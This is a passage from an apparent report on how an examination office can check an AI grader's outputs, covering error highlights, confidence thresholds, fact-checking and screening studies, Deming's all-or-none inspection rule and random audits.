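A tutor without a marked sample has to guess where the system is weak. Those in the workshops guessed that it would do worst on extreme cases. No study of another system can settle whether they were right, but the first half of Stringham and colleagues' experiment shows how unreliable such guesses can be. Before the lesson, participants correctly anticipated the AI's behaviour half the time or less on 12 of the 15 kinds of question, even though many of them worked on language technology. On questions about global facts, they were right 13 per cent of the time. They could also answer that they were uncertain, so not every failure was a confident mistake.

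Checking a hunch about where a grader makes mistakes can take hundreds of answers. Suppose the grader gets 20 per cent of the extreme cases wrong and 10 per cent of the ordinary ones, so a hunch that it does worse on extreme cases is correct and useful. Someone would have to mark about 200 answers of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The workshop participants had 82 answers altogether.

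Still, testing one hunch that someone wrote down before marking the sample has an advantage over searching through many groups, because the worst of twenty groups will look bad by luck alone. Experts can therefore help by proposing a few groups to test, even if their guesses are too unreliable to act on directly.

Faas and colleagues suggest that the interface could show the system's average certainty for each type of exercise, to help tutors understand the system's strengths and weaknesses. This would take less work than marking a sample, but the average would also be high for a type of exercise where the system made many errors with high certainty.

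### Marking suspicious words

Software can also highlight likely errors within an output, as a spell checker does. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with professional translators who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Twenty-four translators did the main task, which covered 64 biomedical abstracts and social media posts. A quarter saw plain text, and the others saw highlights from one of three sources: a program trained on human error annotations, the translation model's own uncertainty, or earlier translators' corrections. The last source marked whatever at least two of three professionals had changed, so it shows roughly how well highlighting could work if software became much better at finding errors.

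None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, and speed depended more on the individual translator. Two-thirds of the translators were slower on biomedical texts with highlights than without them, some taking twice as long. The same proportion were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues think translators may stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix a highlighted style error quickly.

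The overall quality of the translations hardly differed between the groups, but translators in every group had removed most of the problems, which left little room for highlights to help. The difference was clearer for 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as a changed number or a reversed meaning. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of these errors, but only six translators, three for each language, worked without highlights.

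Most translators disliked the highlights anyway. They said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results for the planted errors contradict this. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction", and some ignored them and went back to checking every sentence, as the tutors had gone back to marking every answer. Highlights based on other professionals' corrections were hardly more popular than the automatic ones, so better error detection might not make translators like highlights more.

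In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers each corrected three short AI-written programs, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights. In another, the software highlighted the words and symbols to which the model had assigned the lowest probabilities. In the third, it highlighted those that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when they corrected the same code.

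| | No highlights | Improbable code | Code that others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Programmers were reliably faster with highlights based on others' changes than with highlights on improbable code. It is less certain that they were faster than with no highlights, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit makes the speed comparison imprecise, because most programmers ran out of time when they had highlights on improbable code or none at all. Programmers gave even the highlights based on others' changes only a neutral rating for usefulness, partly because these showed where something was wrong but not what to do about it.

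A model's probabilities are a poor guide to errors because a word can be improbable without being wrong. A programmer can give a variable many sensible names, so the model assigns each one a low probability. The more useful marks were based on corrections people had already made to the same programs, and a company would rarely have such data for new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues hope that a program could be trained on records of programmers' edits to predict where others will make changes.

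*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word in a language model's output made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. A drawback of marking uncertainty at the level of relations instead was that people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty.

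### What happens to errors without a mark

If experts focus on the marked words, they may find it harder to spot errors elsewhere. The evidence from translators' editing is mixed. Dutch translators with highlights changed 6 to 8 per cent of the characters outside the marks, while those who worked on plain text changed 11 or 12 per cent in the same passages (calculated from the published ratios). The two groups edited the marked words about equally often, so the highlights seem only to have reduced editing elsewhere.

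By contrast, Italian translators with highlights edited more outside the marks, changing 8 to 14 per cent of the characters there, compared with 3 or 4 per cent for those without highlights. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may influence how translators respond to highlights, but only three people per language worked on plain text, so chance could also explain the difference between languages. Some edits may also be a matter of taste, so fewer edits don't necessarily mean more missed errors.

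The better highlights seem to have drawn programmers' edits to the marked code without reducing edits to the rest. With these highlights, 87 per cent of the unmarked code survived unchanged. Without highlights, 79 per cent of all the code survived, but that figure includes the faulty passages that the highlights would have marked. When those passages are excluded, a rough calculation from the published averages gives about 87 per cent for the remaining code too.

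One of the programs had two errors. The better highlights marked only the first, and the tests did not detect the second. Three of the nine programmers who saw those highlights fixed the first error but missed the second, as did three of the ten who saw marks on improbable code and two of the eleven who saw no marks. These numbers are too small to show a difference. The three with the better highlights handed in their work sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes compared with 9.1 and 7.5 in the other groups, which may mean that they took the highlights as a complete list of errors.

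Marks can also make a wrong answer look well supported. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link an AI's reasoning to the facts it relies on, rather than marking suspected errors. People checked answers about 15 seconds faster with these highlights, but they also became more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. The researchers estimate that accuracy would still improve overall on a normal mixture of answers, but a reviewer whose job is to catch wrong answers has less reason to want the highlights.

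*SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for marking uncertain passages and warns that users may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. This risk is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim in every answer, because methods that look for inconsistency then find nothing to mark. The paper recommends telling users that an unmarked passage may still be wrong, but it does not test whether they would heed this advice. Highlights also work poorly for omissions. If a drafted reply to a patient leaves out a necessary warning, there are no words to highlight, and the doctor will notice only if she already knows what the reply should contain.

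## Does it work to send people only the borderline or uncertain cases?

Even with highlighted words, an expert still has to open every output. To reduce the reading, the examination office needs a rule that sends some outputs to the tutor and lets the rest through unread. Two such rules can be applied without knowing which kinds of answer the AI grader gets wrong. One picks borderline cases, where an error would change the outcome, and the other picks uncertain cases, where an error is more likely. These cases overlap only partly, because the grade for an answer can be uncertain even when the student will pass easily either way.

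### Scores near the pass mark

Suppose the pass mark is 50 and the system's totals miss the marks students deserve by errors that follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A student with a score of 48 has failed wrongly if the system marked her at least 2 points too low, which is half a standard deviation. For a failing score s, the chance of this is

P(deserved to pass) = P(Z ≥ (50 − s) / 4),

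where Z follows the standard bell curve. The chance is 31 per cent at 48 points, 7 per cent at 44 and practically nil at 30.

These chances fall so quickly that most of the wrongly failed students are in a narrow band of scores. If ten students got each score from 30 to 49, about 14 of the 200 would have deserved to pass, and about 13 of those would be among the 60 who scored 44 or more. By re-marking those 60 tests, which are 30 per cent of the fails, the tutor could find 94 per cent of the wrongly failed students.

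A student just above the pass mark, with 52 points, also has a 31 per cent chance of having deserved to fail. If the tutor reviews only the fails, as one of the computer science groups in the grading workshops proposed, she leaves all such passes uncorrected. She can then only change fails into passes, so the pass rate rises even if the system was neither strict nor lenient. A university may want that, but it should be aware of the effect when it chooses this policy.

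The 31 per cent figure depends on assumptions that the office can check against a sample of independently marked tests. If the system is 2 points too strict on average, a student with 48 has an even chance of having deserved a pass. The formula also assumes that all deserved marks near the pass mark are equally common, but in a class where most students do well, more deserve a little over 50 than a little under. If deserved marks average 65 with a standard deviation of 12, the chance of a wrongful fail rises to 47 per cent at 48 points and 15 per cent at 44.

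The assumption that errors follow a bell curve is least believable far from the pass mark. A system that skips a page of a student's test may turn a 70 into a 30, an error that a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 would practically never produce. The tutor would miss this student by checking only scores between 44 and 49.

### Adding the system's doubt

The system's errors are probably also larger for some students than for others, because some write what the model answer says and others give half-right explanations in their own words. The table shows the chance of a wrongful fail when the errors have a standard deviation of 2, 4 or 8 points.

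| Score | Easy to grade (2 points) | Average (4 points) | Hard to grade (8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 44 | 0.1% | 7% | 23% |
| 30 | practically nil | practically nil | 0.6% |

A student with 44 points whose answers were hard to grade is more likely to have been failed wrongly than one with 48 points whose answers were easy to grade. A tutor who sorts tests only by their distance from the pass mark will therefore check them in the wrong order. Sorting only by the system's uncertainty also gives the wrong order, because uncertainty about a student with 85 points is unlikely to affect whether that student passes. The best order uses both distance and uncertainty, but it requires a reliable measure of the system's uncertainty.

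### Confidence thresholds

The idea that a machine should decline to decide when it is unsure goes back at least to the engineer C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of guessing. Applied to grading, his rule is to hand an output to a person when

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

If the office would spend ten minutes of a tutor's time to prevent one wrong score, and a review takes one minute, the system should send her every answer on which it is less than 90 per cent confident. This assumes that the tutor is always right. If she scores 10 per cent of these answers wrongly, the office must subtract her error rate from the system's, and the threshold falls to 80 per cent.

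Sending people only the uncertain cases requires calibrated confidence figures. For example, 80 per cent of the scores that a calibrated system gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. An office can correct poor calibration using a sample that people have marked. If only 70 per cent of the scores given with 80 per cent confidence turn out to be correct, the office can treat "80" as "70" from then on. But calibration isn't enough, because a system that is right 87 per cent of the time and reports 87 per cent confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet gives the tutor no reason to check one answer before another.

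Yorke (2026) found in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* that a threshold that works with one set-up may fail with another. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. All eight matched human coders' labels at similar rates, from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to each version, under which every label with a score below 0.99 would go to a human reviewer.

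The rule selected between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of the labels, depending on the version. The default version selected 36 per cent, and the remaining labels were 83.6 per cent accurate, compared with 69.6 per cent for all labels. When the model reasoned before answering, the rule selected only 0.9 per cent, and the remaining labels were barely more accurate than the full set (68.7 compared with 68.5 per cent). In that version, the program may have read the confidence score from a point in the text before the final label. The result therefore suggests a possible problem with how an organisation extracts confidence scores, and doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. No reviewers took part, so the experiment didn't test what people would have done with the selected labels.

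### How much work a threshold saves

Raising the threshold makes the system's remaining decisions more accurate but leaves more work for people. Schneider, Richner and Riser (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers*, measured this trade-off for a grader built from an earlier generation of language models. They had about 10 million answers in several languages from an online testing tool, all marked correct or incorrect by teachers. The grader calculates how similar a student's answer is to the teacher's model answer. It accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and leaves the rest to the teacher.

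The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that the teacher marks 98 per cent of the remaining answers correctly, as Schneider and colleagues assume for a teaching assistant.

| Share graded by the system | Accuracy of those grades | Share left to the teacher | Accuracy of all grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.5% | none | 86.5% |
| 62% | 92% | 38% | 94% |
| about 10% | 98% | about 90% | 98% |

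In the middle row, the teacher does 38 per cent of the work, but about six grades in a hundred are wrong, compared with two when everything is marked by hand. To match the teaching assistant's accuracy, the system can grade only a tenth of the answers. A more modern grader would probably do better at every threshold. The figures for this one may overstate its accuracy, because Schneider and colleagues balanced the data by adding wrong answers taken at random from other questions, which were presumably easy to reject.

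In the last row, the system could accept answers but not reject them. Separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting make this possible and let a teacher decide which kind of error the system may make. A university that worries most about undeserved fails could let the system award points on its own but require a person to confirm every zero. The drawback is again that nobody checks the answers that receive undeserved points.

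### Two experiments with fact-checkers

This arrangement depends on the system being accurate on the cases it keeps and on people doing better than the system on the cases it hands over. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the second condition at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. A second AI system searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating this up to 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common verdict.

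The system judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. Paid online participants, who worked without its help, were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent of the time when several judged a sentence and the majority decided. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the majority of the participants was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the system only 60.5 per cent. Using the participants' verdicts for these sentences and the system's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, a gain of 1.6 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance.

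Reviewers add errors as well as correct them, which helps explain why it can work better to send them only the uncertain cases. The system was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, of which 111 were among the 280 uncertain ones. If a reviewer flagged verdicts at the same rates as the EduPanel experts, who flagged 44 per cent of wrong scores and 10 per cent of correct ones, and reversed every verdict she flagged, checking all 1,918 verdicts would fix about 104 wrong ones but reverse about 168 correct ones, a net loss of 64 correct verdicts. Checking only the 280 uncertain ones would fix about 49 and reverse about 17 correct ones, a net gain of 32.

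In a later round, participants could see the web pages and quotations that the system had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. The majority was now right about 84.5 per cent of the uncertain sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. Some of this second gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The gain also relied on several people judging each sentence. Individual participants were right about only 75.1 per cent of the uncertain sentences even with the evidence, so an organisation with one reviewer per case would probably improve less. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which usually makes a threshold look slightly better than it will be on new material. A range of other thresholds below 74 per cent also gave higher accuracy than the system alone.

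The economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) arrived at a similar arrangement in a different way in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They first had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each as true or false. Each statement appeared with a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. Participants could search the web, which the model could not, and earned more for accurate answers.

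When the model's estimate was 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62 per cent of the time. When it was below 33 or above 69 per cent, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the model alone should decide cases with low or high estimates, and people should decide those in between.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
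| People, without the model's estimate | 67.3% (predicted) |
| The model | 73.3% |
| People, with the model's estimate | 73.5% |
| The model if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% (predicted) |
| The model if confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 75.1% (predicted) |

People who decided every case with the model's help were about as accurate as the model alone. They were more accurate than the model where it was unsure but less accurate where it was confident, so giving them only the uncertain cases keeps the improvement and avoids the added errors. In a second stage, new participants worked under several of these arrangements, and the measured accuracies were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Letting the model decide the cases it was confident about again worked best, and showing people its estimates for the rest made no reliable difference.

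In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023) argue from a radiology experiment that the best design gives a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with the AI's help, unless people stop making mistakes in how they use the AI's predictions.

In both fact-checking experiments, accuracy was only two to four percentage points higher than with the AI alone. An organisation that now has people check everything would notice the time saved much more than the improved accuracy.

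### Screening for breast cancer

The best evidence from a setting where errors do harm is MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening by Kristina Lång and colleagues, with more than 100,000 women in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software rated the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans rated 10, and one read the rest. The software group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group.

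The extra cancers found at screening could be ones that would never have done harm. The final results, published in 2026, therefore compare interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those the radiologists missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. That was enough to conclude that screening with the software was no worse, but the lower rate could be due to chance.

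MASAI supports giving some cases more attention than others, but it did not test whether the rest can go unread, because at least one radiologist read every scan. The rule also selected cases with a high risk of cancer, whereas a rule based on uncertainty would have selected those with intermediate risk, where the software's output was inconclusive. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the second reader. An exam office that copied the design would need one tutor to read every answer and another to read the riskiest ones, which would take far longer than the twenty minutes available.

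### Errors the system is sure about

Under this rule, the tutor never sees the system's confident errors, which can outnumber the rest. In the DeepMind experiment, about 125 of the system's 236 errors were in verdicts it gave with more than 62 per cent confidence. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy could not have risen above 93.5 per cent. Schneider and colleagues' grader did somewhat better, in that the 62 per cent of answers it kept contained about 37 per cent of its errors.

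A higher threshold would send more of these errors to people, but it would also send them many correct verdicts on which they are less reliable than the system. In the DeepMind experiment, the advantage over the system alone disappeared at thresholds above about 74 per cent. Choosing the most accurate threshold therefore means knowingly leaving many errors in place, because the people available would introduce more errors than they corrected if they reviewed those cases.

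Asking the system again does not expose an error that it makes every time. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions agreed on the label for 908 questions, and 191 of those labels differed from the human coders'. Some of the coders' labels may be wrong, since a question about a women's refuge can belong under crime or social welfare. But an office that assumed labels were correct whenever the versions agreed would have sent none of the 191 to a person. Repeated grading would also miss the error if a grader consistently failed to recognise a correct but unusual method.

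Schneider and colleagues tried to use the answers a teacher had marked to judge how well the grader did on the unread ones. They reasoned that if the grader did unusually badly on the answers it found difficult, it had probably done badly on the easy ones too. But in samples the size of an exam, accuracy on the two sets was only weakly related. The method reliably revealed a problem only when the researchers made a fifth of the grader's correct decisions wrong in both sets at once. A failure that affected only the easy answers would not show up in the difficult ones, so someone has to check a random sample of confident cases to find such errors.

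Despite this objection, reviewing uncertain cases can find a large share of the errors for the time it takes. But a tutor who has reviewed the whole queue still knows very little about the answers that were never in it, which limits what an office can claim for the rule.

### Whether people do better on hard cases

Answers that are hard for a machine to grade may also be hard for people. Two good tutors can disagree about whether a vague answer deserves a point, and in that case sending it to a tutor only replaces one debatable score with another. The DeepMind participants were also less accurate on the uncertain sentences than on the whole set. Their review helped only because their accuracy fell less than the system's did.

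In grading, people may not have even that advantage. For *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error* (2024), Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues had four tutors regrade 1,600 answers from old exams in 16 university courses without seeing the official grades. Half of the tutors' grades differed from the official grade by no more than 20 per cent of the maximum points, while half of the AI grader's differed by no more than 11 per cent. The AI was closer in 15 of the 16 courses. When the researchers left out six courses in which the tutors had deviated extremely, the AI's grades were still closer, differing from the official grades by an average of 17.7 per cent of the points, compared with 22.1 per cent for the tutors.

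The comparison favours the AI in some ways. The university was testing its own system, which had learned from other grades awarded there, while the tutors were qualified for their courses but had never graded exams in them. Gobrecht and colleagues also treated the official grades as correct, but human examiners had given those grades, so a tutor who departs from them may be less accurate or may just be stricter. The study does show that an office can't assume a tutor will grade better than the AI, but because the 1,600 answers were not selected for difficulty, it doesn't show who does better on the answers an AI is unsure about.

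The office can test whether tutors grade the uncertain answers more accurately than the system does by having them grade a sample without seeing its scores, then comparing both sets of grades with marks agreed by several experts. If the tutors are no closer to the agreed marks, sending them these answers wastes their time. Gobrecht and colleagues suggest reversing the order, so that people grade first and the AI flags large discrepancies for someone to inspect. This keeps the AI from influencing the human grader's judgement, but it doesn't reduce the amount of marking.

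The information shown with a case also affects how well the tutor judges it. The Greek teachers who saw a harsh AI grade corrected only about half of its error, and a tutor who sees the system's uncertain score may do the same. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of showing people the system's work. For uncertain sentences, only showing the search results with selected quotations reliably improved accuracy. With these, participants were right more often when the system was right (79.3 per cent instead of 71.3) and did no worse when it was wrong (64.0 instead of 61.5). When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they accepted its mistakes despite several warnings that it could be wrong.

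Much of this follows from how the cases were chosen. They go to a reviewer because the system's judgement on them is unreliable, so that judgement is of little use to the reviewer. For an exam answer, the equivalent of the quotations might be the relevant lines of the marking scheme and similar answers that tutors have already marked. Agarwal and colleagues found less reason to hide the system's estimate, since participants who saw it did about as well as those who didn't. However, they showed only a probability close to one half, which gives a reader little guidance.

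The benefit of combining people and AI changes as each improves. With practice, the DeepMind participants' individual accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. At that point, the quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in their experiment, the best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than before. This arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything.

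That estimate combines the new model's confidence with the behaviour of the 2024 participants, so it is not a new experiment. Recent models are also very good at judging statements based on Wikipedia. Still, the estimate suggests that for some tasks, accuracy will soon be a weak reason for having people decide the uncertain cases. An office would then need a different reason to keep people in that role, or other work for them to do.

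### A queue of nothing but hard cases

A tutor who marks every answer gets some relief from the ones that are plainly right. If the system removes those, every answer she sees is hard to judge. None of these studies measured how tiring that is. Schneider and colleagues raise the possibility that teachers might instead be more satisfied if they could concentrate on the difficult answers, but they leave this for a future study.

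Sending people only the uncertain cases could work well or badly. One of the psychologists in the grading workshops would have started with those cases. About 40 per cent of the system's verdicts on the uncertain DeepMind sentences were wrong, compared with 12 per cent overall, so a reviewer would often find an error. People tend to overlook errors when they are rare, so a reviewer should be less likely to miss them here. The work is also less monotonous than approving one correct score after another. But a tutor who has to decide forty close calls in a row may become careless, and she will seldom know whether she was right.

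Hard cases probably take longer than average, so the share of cases automated overstates the time saved. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the model rated it as certainly true than when it put the probability at 50 per cent. If an automated grader passes 38 per cent of answers to a teacher, and those take one and a half times as long as the average answer, she still has 57 per cent of the original work. If her office cut her hours in proportion to the number of answers, she would have more to read than time allows, as the workshop participants did at the start.

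The DeepMind experiment shows how hard it is to measure this effect. Participants judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round, which covered all the sentences, and about 14 in the second, which covered only those with lower confidence. In the third round, more practised participants judged the full set again at only 13 an hour, so something other than difficulty, perhaps greater care, must have slowed people down.

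An office could make the queue easier by mixing in some answers on which the system is confident. Checking them would take the tutor time, and most would contain no error. But if the office chose them at random, she might also catch some of the errors that the threshold would otherwise keep out of her queue.

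## How should checking time be divided so that unexpected errors are still found?

Each randomly chosen answer in the tutor's queue takes time she could spend on answers more likely to be wrong, so the examination office needs to know when a check is worth making. Factories face the same choice when they decide whether to inspect parts before using them. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave them a rule for this, the all-or-none rule, in *Out of the Crisis*.

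SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a consultancy's newsletter, sets out the reasoning. Let p be the share of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. Inspection costs k₁ per part, and going without it costs p × k₂ per part on average. (The factory has to replace a defective part either way, so that cost cancels out.) Inspection is therefore cheaper when

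p > k₁ / k₂.

If all the parts are equally likely to be defective, this holds for all of them or none, so the factory should inspect all or none.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit at 30 cents each, although only 0.015 per cent were defective and repairing a television cost $30. Testing would have paid only if more than 1 per cent had been defective. With 60 circuits in each television, the company wasted almost $18 a set. In another example, a department store found mistakes in one transaction in a thousand. A check cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking every transaction would pay if more than one in 2,000 contained a mistake, and the store was right to do it.

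### When the inspector makes mistakes

Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect. If a reviewer finds only some errors, the office pays for the check and still bears the cost of those she misses:

cost without a check = error rate × cost of a missed error

cost with a check = cost of checking + error rate × (1 − hit rate) × cost of a missed error

The check is worthwhile when the first cost exceeds the second, which gives

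error rate × hit rate × cost of a missed error > cost of checking one output.

If the department store's inspector caught 44 per cent of errors, as the EduPanel experts did, checking would save an average of 0.001 × 0.44 × $500 = 22 cents per transaction. Each check costs 25 cents, so the store should stop checking.

Suppose again that preventing a wrong score is worth ten minutes of the tutor's time and that checking a score takes one minute. If she catches every error, she should check any group of answers in which more than 10 per cent of the scores are wrong. If she catches only 44 per cent of errors, the threshold rises to 23 per cent. If she also questions 10 per cent of the correct scores and needs two more minutes to settle each false alarm, the threshold rises to about 26 per cent.

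Deming's rule also requires a stable process. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, says the rule depends on two critical conditions: control charts monitor the process continuously, and no batches arrive from periods when it was out of control. SPC for Excel cautions that even a factory that has stopped routine inspection must inspect enough parts to know that the process is still stable.

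AI systems often fail to meet this condition. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) says that a system's performance can decline without any obvious failure when its data change. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* recommends continuous monitoring because the performance of AI models is unstable over time and differs between institutions. An office therefore has a reason to check a few outputs even in groups where the rule advises against checking. The all-or-none rule doesn't account for what the office learns from these checks about the outputs it didn't check.

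The harm from a missed error is also harder to measure in grading than in manufacturing. A factory finds a television's bad circuit at the final test and knows what the repair costs. But a student may never find out that a fail was undeserved, so the office has to judge how much that error matters.

### All 1,000 outputs or the worst 200?

The rule applies separately to each group with its own error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and 30 of those errors are in a recognisable group of 200 outputs. The error rate is 15 per cent inside the group and 2.5 per cent outside it. The table assumes that the reviewer has the same rates as the EduPanel experts and spends one minute on each output.

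| | Check all 1,000 | Check only the group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors within reach | 50 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 22 | 13 |
| Correct outputs questioned | 95 | 17 |
| Time | 1,000 minutes | 200 minutes |

The full check catches more errors, but the extra ones are expensive. Inside the group, the reviewer catches an error every 15 minutes on average, and outside it only every 91 minutes. If preventing an error is worth between 15 and 91 minutes of her time, she should check the group and leave the rest. Below that range neither check is worthwhile, and above it she should check everything. (These figures leave out the time she needs to settle false alarms.)

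She could also spend all 1,000 minutes on the group, at five minutes per output. To catch more errors than the full check, she would then need to find more than 22 of the 30, a hit rate above 73 per cent. If she still questioned a tenth of the correct outputs, her sensitivity (d′) would have to rise from 1.13 to 1.90. She would miss the 20 errors outside the group however carefully she worked.

More time alone probably would not raise her hit rate that far. The experiments with EduPanel, the browser agent and the emissions tables did not vary the time per output, so their evidence on this is only indirect. People who checked the agent's answers had about five minutes for each and still missed nearly half of the errors. The EduPanel experts missed more than half, although they had already scored each video themselves.

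In the Google DeepMind experiment, participants were slower but more accurate in the third round than in the first. The extra time may have improved their accuracy, but so may the practice they had gained by then.

Whether a reviewer finds an error probably depends more on the kind of error than on the time spent checking. Workers who spent under a minute on each emissions figure caught most of the wrong digits but missed most of the errors that required them to apply a definition. More time helps reviewers who hurry past mistakes they would recognise, but it does little for those who have misunderstood the marking scheme, unless they use the time to look things up or ask someone.

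A second reviewer may be a better use of the time. If two people check the group independently and each catches 44 per cent of the errors, at least one of them will catch a given error 69 per cent of the time (1 − 0.56²). Together they would find about 21 errors in 400 minutes, nearly as many as one person finds in 1,000 minutes by checking everything. They would also question about 32 correct outputs. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two tutors with the same training tend to overlook the same subtle mistakes.

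### What a random audit can establish

The office chose the group because of errors it already knew about. If the system starts attaching answers to the wrong students, those errors may turn up anywhere, and a random audit gives the office a chance to find them.

A random audit that finds no errors still provides an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 randomly chosen outputs are all correct is

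(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If 1 per cent of outputs contain errors, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is 4.9 per cent. An office that finds no errors in 300 outputs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked. After 100 correct outputs, the limit is about 3 per cent. For samples as small as 20, the rule gives a slightly high figure of 15 per cent, compared with an exact limit of 14 per cent.

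The same formula gives the chance of discovering an unexpected kind of error. If the error affects one output in a hundred, an audit of 300 outputs has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example, but an audit of 20 has only an 18 per cent chance. A tutor with twenty minutes therefore can't audit the system alone, but fifteen tutors who each check twenty random answers could pool their results, provided they all used the same version of the system for similar work.

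The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see. With a hit rate of 44 per cent, 300 apparently correct outputs would only put the error rate below about 2.3 per cent. False alarms distort the result in the other direction. If 5 per cent of the outputs are wrong, auditors with the EduPanel experts' rates would flag

0.05 × 0.44 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 11.7 per cent

of the sample, more than twice the true share. This is an old problem in industry, and Derman, Lieberman and Ross (2009), in *On Sampling Inspection in the Presence of Inspection Errors*, studied how to estimate the number of defective units in a large lot when the inspectors make mistakes.

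An office that knows how often its auditors make mistakes can correct the estimate, but auditing more carefully is safer. An audit covers few outputs, so the office can have two people mark each one without seeing the system's score. Queen Mary University of London's *EduMark AI* describes a pilot with a similar arrangement called shadow marking, in which educators and an AI assessed the same anonymised work in parallel.

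### Why suspicious cases are not enough

If, to save time, an office audits only the outputs that look suspicious, it won't learn how many of the others are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs look suspicious, and the office checks 100 of those and finds 15 errors. It can estimate that about 15 per cent of the suspicious group is wrong. But the audit would give the same result whether 2.5 per cent of the other 800 were wrong, for an overall error rate of 5 per cent, or a new fault had spoiled 20 per cent of them, for an overall rate of 19 per cent.

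The 15 per cent is an upper limit only if the outputs the office suspected are worse than the rest, which is one of the things an audit should test.

The office can still check suspicious outputs more often than others, as long as it also draws a random sample from the rest. Suppose it finds 15 errors among 100 outputs from the group and 2 among 80 from outside it. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives

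0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.

Checking outputs outside the group can mean catching only slightly fewer errors. If the reviewer has 200 minutes and spends 50 of them on 50 randomly chosen outputs outside the group, she catches about three fewer errors on average. If all 50 outputs are correct, the office can put the error rate outside the group below about 6 per cent. After six such piles, it would have checked 300 random outputs, and if all were correct, the limit would fall to about 1 per cent. Having no random sample therefore seems hard to justify, but the right size depends on how fast the system changes and how much harm an unnoticed fault could do.

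Some universities may already have a suitable procedure. Participants in an AI marking trial run by Jisc, a non-profit that supports UK universities and colleges with digital technology, worried that the tools could produce slightly different outputs for the same work. Jisc replied that human markers also differ and that many institutions already have moderation processes to smooth out such differences, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026). If moderators look mainly at fails and borderline work, they would need to add a random sample to estimate the AI's error rate.

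### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

A random audit measures the system, but to measure the reviewer, the office can plant errors and count how many she catches. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images. After the screener reports or misses the weapon, a message reveals that it was a test. The airport knows where every fictitious weapon is, so it can calculate a hit rate. It can't do this for real weapons because it can't count the ones nobody noticed.

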